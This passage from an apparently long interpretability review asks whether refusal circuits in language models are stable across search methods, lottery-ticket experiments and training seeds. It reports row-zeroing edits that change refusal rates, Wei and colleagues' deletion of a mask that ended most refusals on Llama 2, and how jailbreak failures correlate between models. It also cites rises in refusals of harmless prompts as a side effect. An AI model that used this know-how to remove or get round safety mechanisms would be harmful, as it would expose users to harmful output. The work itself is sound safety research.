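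Some agreement remains. When Li and colleagues removed the top 9% of utility weights instead of the top 1%, Wanda's score fell only slightly further, to 0.27, while ten random sets would score almost zero. The remaining core therefore includes more than weights that narrowly missed the utility cut-off. It may still partly reflect wording, since the recorded refusals all mean much the same thing.

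Repeatability doesn't prove that a ranking is right, either. Eswar and colleagues tested seven rankings of matrix rows in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each ranking, they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table shows four of the rankings for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. Mean activation ranks rows by the size of their outputs. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) trace the model's output back to the rows that contributed to it.

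| Ranking | Overlap of masks from 8 and 128 examples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, by row | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.63 | 830 |

Removing the rows that the two most repeatable rankings marked as dispensable destroyed the model. Part of the reason may be that Eswar and colleagues pooled the rows of all layers into one list, so a score that runs low in some layers can empty them. In a control, they removed as many rows from each layer as LRP had, but picked them at random. Perplexity was 459, better than with LRP's choices, so LRP's advantage over Wanda seems to come from how many rows it removed in each layer. Integrated gradients did beat its own control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301. The Wanda searches for refusal weights take a fixed share of every row or matrix, which avoids emptying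 a layer. The test therefore shows that a stable ranking can be badly wrong, but not that Wanda fails to find refusal weights.

### Different harms, different components

Li and colleagues also ran searches on datasets that each covered one kind of harm, with five categories for SNIP and Wanda, including drugs and cybercrime, and twelve for SafeNeuron. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar prompts had masks that overlapped more, with correlations between prompt similarity and mask overlap of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. But the five categories used for SNIP and Wanda make only ten pairs, which are not independent because each category appears in four of them. Even if they were independent, the SNIP correlations for Llama 2 7B would not be statistically significant, with p-values of 0.10 to 0.13.

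Eswar and colleagues found a clearer grouping in Qwen3 8B when they used LRP to rank rows by their effect on refusal. The top 1% of rows for hate and for crime overlapped by 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests by 0.287. Pairs with one category from each group overlapped by at most 0.13. The same two groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, but less distinctly.

If different harms rely partly on different components, the subnetwork found by searching on mixed prompts should depend on the proportion of each harm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this on simpler tasks, combining two in one search and varying their proportions. When 30% of the examples came from one task, finishing a sentence with the right name, the resulting circuit scored 88% as well on that task as a circuit found for it alone. At 40% the two circuits scored equally,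 and with no examples from the task, the circuit's score on it was negative. By analogy, a kind of harm that makes up a few per cent of a safety dataset may have little effect on which components the mask selects.

### Separate circuits that do the same job

Simple tasks are also useful for testing whether one model can contain several complete circuits, because a right answer is easy to recognise. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same name task, which involves completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched GPT-2 repeatedly for small sets of connections between components, each set able to do the task alone. In some runs they penalised the search for reusing connections from earlier circuits.

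Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every example right with all other connections switched off. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, about twice the chance level. Twenty searches without the penalty produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95%. Together these circuits used 6,560 different connections, but only 20 of those appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism inside the model.

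Chen and colleagues' own data complicate that conclusion. With the penalty, all 20 circuits shared only 11 of 7,382 connections, an overlap of 0.0015. Yet those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. When they barred the search from using those three, it found no circuit above 80% for the full task, though it did find good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately. About 1% of each circuit therefore accounted for most of its accuracy, which the overlap score doesn't show because it counts every connection equally. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the weights common to all ten of their sets have a similar role in refusal.

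The search method also affected the results. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time. When Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order in which it visited a layer's attention heads, the resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 connections. With another method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when the circuit only had to favor the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. Fewer circuits can meet a demanding target. Many refusal searches use an easier one, such as the first word of the reply.

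Chen and colleagues also prove that several different circuits for a task must exist under certain assumptions, including that the connections' contributions to the output add up approximately linearly. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones will have nearly the same total contribution. Small differences in that total don't matter as long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The proof shows that several subsets could do the task, not that the intact model uses them as separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after others fail. But a test that switches off everything outside a circuit can't establish that the circuit is active when the whole model is running.

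### Two ways to make a model refuse

Eswar and colleagues report the closest equivalent for refusal. Using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they scored how much more strongly each row pushed the model to begin its reply with compliance on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. They then set the highest-scoring rows to zero, sparing those important for ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 49% of hateful requests. It refused 82% after they zeroed the rows chosen by LRP and 84% after they zeroed those chosen by integrated gradients. When they instead zeroed random rows, the same number in each layer as LRP had chosen, it refused 27%.

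The top 1% of rows as ranked by the two methods overlapped by only 3 to 6% in all four models and for all five kinds of harm, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" where many different masks suffice.

The two sets are not completely separate, since an overlap of 3 to 6% means that 6 to 11% of each method's rows also appear in the other's. The experiments don't show what happens without those shared rows. The overlap was also measured between sets that each held 1% of rows, whereas the edits for hate removed 2% of rows with LRP and 0.5% with integrated gradients. Both edits had broad side effects, raising refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from about 30% to roughly 80% and lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems by more than 20 percentage points.

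A more basic problem with calling this redundancy is that the edits install refusal by removing rows that promote compliance. If compliance depends on a chain of steps, breaking any step will stop it, and two searches that break different steps will return different rows. Consistent with this, LRP favoured late layers in Llama 3.1 8B and integrated gradients favoured early ones. If there were two parallel mechanisms for compliance, removing one should have left the other working. The result would also fit compliance that depends on many small contributions, since removing any large enough group of them could tip the balance towards refusal. Eswar and colleagues say that they tested whether their row sets are sufficient, not whether any of them is necessary.

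### Telling noisy searches from real redundancy

Low overlap between masks could mean that the search methods are poor or that the model really has several ways to refuse. The more plausible explanation depends on the method. SNIP and Wanda compute a fixed score for every weight, so if a model had two equivalent subnetworks, they should score both in the same way each time rather than select one. Disagreement between SNIP masks therefore suggests small samples if the prompts come from the same source, and real differences in the prompts if they come from different sources. Several ways to refuse are a better explanation when a method builds a circuit step by step or by gradient descent, because it can end at any one of several solutions.

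Larger samples would help to separate these causes. Li and colleagues used 128 examples for each SNIP or Wanda search. If sampling noise is the cause, masks from independent samples of the same source should converge as the samples grow. Eswar and colleagues found that LRP's masks overlapped more with the 128-example mask as they added data, from 0.63 with 8 examples to 0.86 with 64. But each smaller sample was part of the larger one, which inflates the overlap.

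A direct test would take two masks, A and B, from separate searches and remove them in different combinations. The possible internal arrangements predict different results:

| Arrangement | Remove A only | Remove only what A and B share | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core, found by noisy searches | refusal ends | refusal ends | refusal ends |
| Two parallel subnetworks | refusal survives | refusal survives | refusal ends |
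| One chain, with different links in A and B | refusal ends | refusal survives | refusal ends |
| Many small contributors | refusal weakens | refusal weakens slightly | refusal weakens further |

Each mask would also need testing on the prompts that produced the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for their copying circuits, with a test sensitive enough to detect an advantage of about one to three percentage points on a circuit's own kind of input. They also warn against the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only those the search chose. The shortcut raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them. To find the stable part of a circuit, they recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

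Wei and colleagues have already done one of these removals on Llama 2, where deleting a single mask ended most refusals of plain harmful requests. If a second, independent refusal subnetwork had existed outside that mask, most of those refusals should have survived. Some doubt remains because refusals were identified by stock phrases and the deletion also reduced the model's general ability. Still, the result fits a single core, a chain or many small contributors better than two parallel subnetworks.

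## Lottery-ticket experiments on masks, starting weights and random seeds

The searches described so far each examined one finished model, so they do not show whether training the model again would produce the same subnetwork. The oldest evidence on that question comes from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, most of it from 2019 and 2020. This research covers image classifiers and BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, and none of it measures refusal or honesty.

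In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone, from those same weights and for no longer. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. A ticket consists of a mask, which selects the subnetwork, and a set of starting weights.

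### Iterative magnitude pruning

The usual way to find a ticket is iterative magnitude pruning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describe a general version:

1. Start from random weights W₀, train for k steps, and save the result, W_k.
2. Train to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
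4. Rewind the surviving weights to their values in W_k and go back to step 2, keeping the removed weights at zero.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The trained values are used only to choose the mask, and rewinding then discards them. The original experiments used k = 0. When k is larger, the starting weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues drop the term "winning ticket" and call a subnetwork that reaches full accuracy "matching".

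Two controls test whether a ticket depends on both its mask and its starting weights. One keeps the starting weights but uses a random mask of the same size, and the other keeps the mask but draws new random weights. Frankle and colleagues ran both on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with k = 0. At a low learning rate, a ticket with 8.6% of the weights reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the full network. The random mask gave 85.7% and the new weights 84.7%, so both parts mattered. At the standard learning rate, a ticket with 16.8% of the weights reached only about 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for the full network, and both controls did as well as the ticket.

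### When two training runs reach the same solution

To explain why tickets win in some settings and fail in others, Frankle and colleagues measured how much the outcome of training depends on the order of the data. They took a network at step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results, W₁ and W₂. With E(W) for the error of a network with weights W, the error barrier is

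barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 values of α and called a network stable when the barrier was below two percentage points.

The barrier can differ greatly between pairs of networks even when all the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by a and then by b, with the input itself as the correct output. For an input of 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². Training runs that end at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have zero error. The error on the line between them is highest at the midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), where the output is 1.125 and the error is 0.016, so the barrier is 0.016. A run that ends at (−1, −1) also has zero error, but the midpoint between it and (1, 1) is (0, 0), where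 the error is 1, so the barrier for that pair is 1.

In real networks, the result depended on when the copies separated. Copies that separated at the very start had such high barriers that networks between them did no better than guessing, except in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Later copies ended up connected:

| Network | Images | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
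|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

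The pruned networks in the table became stable and reached full accuracy from roughly the same rewinding point. When rewound further back, they were unstable and didn't reach full accuracy. Stability doesn't guarantee full accuracy, though. When fewer than 13.4% of ResNet-20's weights remained, no rewinding point gave full accuracy. LeNet with a random mask was close to stable but scored 96.7%, against 98.3% for the full network.

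Early training is sensitive to much smaller changes than a new data order. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), changing a single weight early in training made two otherwise identical runs diverge.

While these experiments compare trained networks, *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (Grosse and Backes, 2020) compares masks. For each of five sets of starting weights, Grosse and Backes trained a small image classifier five times, with different randomness in each run, and pruned each trained network separately. Masks from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Frankle and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this, because Grosse and Backes rewound to the very start, where most of the networks in the table above were unstable. When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness, overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on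 different datasets.

### Same function, different numbering

Two masks can also fail to overlap because matching parts are numbered differently in the two networks. Networks A and B below each have two inputs and three hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the total of these products.

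| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, incoming weights | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| A, outgoing weight | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B, incoming weights | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B, outgoing weight | −2 | 3 | 1 |

For the input (2, 1), A's units contribute 6, 2 and −2, and B's contribute −2, 6 and 2. Both networks output 6, and they agree on every other input because B is A with its units moved one place along. If a search keeps only the unit that contributes most, it returns unit 1 for A and unit 2 for B. The overlap is zero, although the two searches found the same unit. Averaging the weights of A and B gives a network that outputs 4 for this input, so there is a barrier between two networks that are identical except for the order of their units.

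Researchers call this permutation symmetry. It also applies to transformers, since a layer sums the outputs of its heads and neurons, and their order doesn't change the sum. A layer with 11,008 neurons has 11,008! equivalent orderings. One way around the problem is to match attention heads by what they do instead of by index.

Grosse and Backes argue that symmetry doesn't explain their low overlaps, because no two of their pruned networks gave identical outputs. That rules out exact copies, but two runs could still have learned roughly the same units in a different order, which would also make their outputs differ slightly.

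Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested approximate symmetry directly. They trained two full networks, A and B, from different random weights and pruned A to get a mask. They then looked, layer by layer, for the reordering of A's units that best matched the activity of B's units on the training images, and applied it to the mask. Finally, they rewound B to an early checkpoint and trained it with the reordered mask.

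| Network and images | Weights kept | A's weights, A's mask | B's weights, A's mask | B's weights, reordered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 3% | 56.9% | 49.2% | 52.6% |
| ResNet20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 3% | 81.1% | 76.9% | 79.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 5% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

The figures are accuracies after rewinding to epoch 50 of 200 for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and epoch 25 of 80 for ImageNet. Reordering recovered 45%, 64% and 27% of the accuracy lost by moving the mask to B. Adnan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to imperfect matching, because their matching algorithm is approximate. Supporting this, the matching was more accurate in wider networks, where the reordered mask also came closest to the original ticket. Without rewinding, when training started from B's random weights, the reordered mask raised the wide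 network's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

So different numbering of the units explains a substantial part of why a mask fails in a new network, but it may not explain all of it. In their main experiments, Adnan and colleagues matched the units only after both networks had finished training, but on CIFAR-10 they found that they could also match them earlier in B's training.

Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, made masks work from new random weights without any reordering. They copied the sign of every surviving weight along with the mask and randomized only the magnitudes. They first had to train the original network differently, so that it depended less on the learned values in its normalization layers, which rescale activations. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with 27% of its weights then reached 74.65% accuracy, compared with 75.26% for the full network. Using signs from a standard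 pruning method gave 73.20%.

The signs probably help because they break the symmetry. In the three-unit example, only one of A's units has a negative incoming weight. A new network that starts with the same signs in the same places is more likely to learn that unit's function in the same position. Consistent with this, Oh and colleagues found low error barriers between the new networks and the original. The mask alone therefore did not fully describe the subnetwork, and adding each weight's sign, which takes one bit, supplied much of the missing information.

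### Tickets that work for other tasks

A ticket may also suit many tasks besides the one used to find it. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) used six image datasets, finding tickets on one and training them on another. Tickets from the two largest, ImageNet and Places365, did nearly as well on each of the other datasets as tickets found there. Variety mattered as well as size, since tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than tickets from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images (50,000) but a tenth as many classes. Tickets also transferred between two training algorithms. Much of what a pruning search finds can therefore be useful for learning in general. The same problem arises in refusal searches, where some weights rank high for every task.

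BERT brings this work closer to chat models, because its tickets start from pretrained weights. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and researchers adapt it to a task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, found winning tickets for all eleven tasks they tried, after removing between 40% and 90% of the weights. Four of the tasks show the range:

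| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Resolving pronouns (WNLI) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

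The WNLI result means little, because even the full model does about as well as always giving the more common answer. On the other three, both controls do much worse. Rewinding to a point during fine-tuning did not notably improve the results, so pretraining seems to serve the purpose that the first few per cent of training served for the image classifiers.

To compare transfer fairly, Chen and colleagues removed 70% of the weights for every task. Only three of the eleven masks performed as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. But the mask they found using BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words, did at least as well as each task's own mask. They call this mask universal, although removing 70% of the weights is too much for some tasks, where even the task's own mask does worse than full BERT.

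Their overlap comparison suggests that similarity between masks may not predict whether one can replace another. The masks for the ten fine-tuning tasks shared many of their removed weights, while the pretraining mask differed more from the rest. Yet the pretraining mask transferred to every task, and the similar masks mostly could not replace each other without some loss in performance. The loss was often small. If a loss of 2.5 points is acceptable, seven of the eleven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks.

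### Five fine-tuning runs of BERT

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested whether pruning keeps the same heads when fine-tuning is repeated. They fine-tuned BERT on nine tasks, using five seeds for each. The seeds changed the random initial weights of the new output layer, but every run started from the same pretrained weights. They then removed the least important heads and feed-forward layers, a few at a time, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

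They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the average share of pairs of runs that agree on whether a head survived, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how many heads survive overall. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half the heads survive, chance agreement is 0.5, and two runs with these kappa values agree on about 58 to 66% of heads. The corresponding Jaccard overlap is 0.40 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 by chance.

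All five runs started from the same model, so numbering can't explain this disagreement. Prasanna and colleagues attribute it to most heads having similarly low importance scores. A search could remove any of these heads with about equal success, and small differences between runs decide which ones go. The runs may therefore disagree mostly about heads that hardly matter. The heads and feed-forward layers that survived in all five runs support this reading. For most tasks they made up only 10 to 26% of the model's weights, and a model reduced to them lost about 10 points on average.

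The title's claim that all tickets win comes from another result. Prasanna and colleagues also built "bad" subnetworks from the heads and feed-forward layers that pruning had removed, restored their pretrained weights, and fine-tuned them. These averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as an older kind of language model trained for those tasks, and 0.80 on MNLI. But the "good" subnetworks were usually more than half of the model, so a "bad" one of the same size had to include some of the same parts. And when the subnetworks were made of single weights, the "bad" ones averaged only 0.51, no better than a randomly pruned BERT with random weights. So the claim does not hold when the search selects single weights, as SNIP and Wanda do.

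### Learning a behaviour and producing it

A subnetwork counts as a winning ticket because of how well it can learn. A safety subnetwork matters because of what it does in the finished model. *SafeEvo* (2026), for instance, defines a refusal circuit as a sparse set of components that can express refusal in isolation. (Neither is the same as the set of weights that reinforcement learning happens to change.)

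A subnetwork may be able to learn a behavior even if it contains none of the components that produce that behavior in the finished model. Suppose head 7 produces a chat model's refusals. If a researcher removes head 7 from the base model and repeats the safety training, head 9 might learn to produce refusals instead. The network without head 7 would then be a winning ticket for refusal. Conversely, a set of heads that produces every refusal in the finished model might be unable to learn refusal if trained alone. The trainability of BERT's "bad" subnetworks is therefore no evidence that refusal has backup circuits in a finished model. It does suggest that further training could rebuild refusal, or compliance, in components that a safety mask leaves out.

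Permutation symmetry applies to safety subnetworks as it does to tickets, so refusal masks from separately pretrained models can't be compared by matching component indices. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model avoid this problem, and their outcomes should be more alike. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The BERT results suggest that the masks could still disagree if the search has to choose among many components of low importance. A short list of high-scoring components that recur in every run would be better evidence of a stable subnetwork than the overlap of whole masks. It is uncertain how far the BERT figures apply to refusal, since BERT's tickets keep 10 to 60% of the weights, while the safety subnetworks in Llama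 2 amount to about 3%.

### "Unsafe tickets"

Safety researchers have since adopted the term "ticket". *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chat models contain "unsafe tickets", subnetworks left over from pretraining that produce harmful replies, and that removing them reveals a "safety ticket".

They collect safe and unsafe replies from the model itself and compute a Wanda score for every weight on each set. They then divide the unsafe score by the safe score plus a small constant. Both scores contain the size of the weight, which nearly cancels:

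|W_ij|·‖X_j, unsafe‖ / (|W_ij|·‖X_j, safe‖ + ε) ≈ ‖X_j, unsafe‖ / ‖X_j, safe‖

The remainder depends only on the input j, so the method mostly ranks the inputs to a matrix rather than its individual weights. It removes the top 10% of weights from the matrix with the highest score, recalculates, and repeats until it has removed 3% of the model's weights.

In Mistral 7B Instruct, the best version of the method cut unsafe replies on HarmBench from 22.8% to 1.2%. However, refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a judge model's rating of ordinary answers fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Part of the safety gain therefore came from the model refusing more often in general. Such refusals also rose in Gemma 7B, from 42.5% to 65.0%, but fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been weakened by fine-tuning.

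These results are useful for pruning, but they don't test the lottery ticket hypothesis. Si and colleagues never rewind or retrain the remaining weights, so their experiment doesn't show what the subnetwork could learn. They also don't report results for a random mask of the same size or compare training seeds. Their "safety ticket" keeps 97% of the model, and in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, even random masks matched the full ResNet-20 when more than 80% of the weights remained. A ticket that large would therefore be weak evidence even after retraining.

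To test the hypothesis for refusal, researchers would have to apply a much sparser mask to the base model, repeat the safety training with only the surviving weights, and compare refusal, over-refusal and utility with the full model's. Testing random masks of the same density would show whether the choice of weights matters, and repeating the procedure with several training seeds would show whether the search finds the same weights each time.

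## Whether models trained from different seeds develop the same circuits

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different neural networks learn analogous features and circuits, an idea now known as the universality hypothesis. Under the strong form, or component stability across seeds, a model retrained from a new seed has the same components connected in the same way, apart from their numbering. Under the weak form, or functional stability, the new model computes the same function but may do so by other means. Researchers could find the refusal heads in one model and then look up their counterparts in another only if the strong form holds.

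In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned to track nested brackets. In most of them, the attention in layer 1 specialized in matching distant brackets, but a model trained from one further seed reached comparable accuracy with layer 0 specialized instead.

### Matching attention heads across 1,210 models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured how well attention heads recur across training seeds. They trained 24 of their 26 architectures from 50 seeds each. These 24 combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and with one of two training algorithms. They trained the other two, which are the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), from five seeds each.

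The stability score for a head in model A takes four steps:

1. Run 100 prompts through model A and a second model B, and record each head's attention scores as a table with one row and one column per token.
2. Take a head in the same layer of B, compute the cosine similarity between its table and that of A's head, and average over the prompts.
3. Do this for every head in that layer of B and keep the highest average.
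4. Repeat with every other model of the same architecture and average the results.

If s_ij is the average similarity between head i in A and head j in B, the score is

S_i = average over models B of (max over j of s_ij)

Because step 3 tries every head in the layer, permutation symmetry doesn't affect the score.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, trained with Adam, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the network. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip.

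A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is √(H/n), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall could come from the drop in this baseline.

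Within a single model, heads in the same layer also resemble each other closely in early and late layers, but less so in the middle layers. A head in layer 1 can therefore be a good match for almost any layer 1 head in another model, and several heads can share the same match. Some of the dip in the score in the middle layers must reflect this difference, because the score doesn't subtract the baseline similarity between heads in the same layer.

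Bali and colleagues also switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They report that in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more, and suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate. The evidence for this is weak. They describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and in a layer with only eight heads, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

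Weight decay had a clearer effect. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so the researchers tried AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Stability rose substantially in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Developers of large models usually train with AdamW, so the Adam results probably overstate how unstable the heads in those models are.

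### Neurons that recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained from different seeds develop the same neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated best with its own.

Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which the head study did not do. They repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer to see how good a match they would find if individual neurons had no special status. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

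They acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis. The test also looks for one-to-one matches, so it misses anything that one model computes with a single neuron and another with a group. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. They also tended to have large weights, which suggests they matter, because weight decay would otherwise have shrunk them. So the strong form of the hypothesis seems to hold for a small minority of neurons and to fail for most of the rest.

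### What varies less than the components

The residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether prompts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in another. CKA and the head score use different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little. CKA also ignores rotations, so two streams can score as identical even though every coordinate has a different meaning.

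Models trained from different seeds seem to learn roughly the same features but represent them in different directions, at least in Pythia 70M. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine seeds of that model using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than predicting their average would. After McCann rotated the second model's activations with a single matrix, fitted on one batch of text, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

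Attention also looks more alike across models when it is summed over heads than when it is compared head by head. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, added up the attention that each token receives from all heads, weighted by how much each head writes. Across 67 models from many developers, a model's totals for a document had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. The way attention was divided among heads differed much more between models. Even after heads were grouped into ten bands by depth, the correlation between models of different architectures was only 0.37, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the documents in one model.

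Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, ignored internal parts altogether and compared predictions. For two models that give the next token s probabilities p(s) and q(s), they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = sum over s of p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

which is zero when the predictions are identical. They averaged it over pairs from five seeds of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

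| Training steps | Change between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | little change | almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rapid convergence | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | rapid divergence | how to use context |
| after 2,000 | slow reconvergence | how to copy patterns from earlier in the text, among other things |

Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout, though models from different seeds improved in different ways. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words and function words converged well, but those of rare words were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. This is evidence that functional stability across seeds improves with size, at least up to 410 million parameters.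 Such stability doesn't require any particular head or neuron to recur.

### Refusal after a second training run

Heads vary most across seeds in the middle layers, where studies often locate refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal circuits are unstable. Bali and colleagues studied base models that had never learned to refuse, and a refusal direction found in a middle layer can also come from heads in any earlier layer. Testing whether refusal circuits are stable requires models with safety training, and two studies have repeated that training.

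In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (also circulated as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated only the training stages after pretraining. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when a model that already followed instructions received safety training. Across five training seeds, the overlap between the selected neurons and the correlation between their rankings both exceeded 95%.

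The experiment was close to the most favourable case possible for finding agreement across seeds. All runs started from the same pretrained model, and the training method could only multiply each neuron's activation by a learned factor, not change what the neuron responds to. The same factor produces a larger change in a neuron that already fires strongly, so much of the ranking of neurons may have been fixed before safety training began.

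Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also compared models from different pretraining runs. They started from public one-billion-parameter base models, pretrained with three seeds on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, they correlated the two models' rates of failing to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

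| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| the same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| the same data and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| the same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

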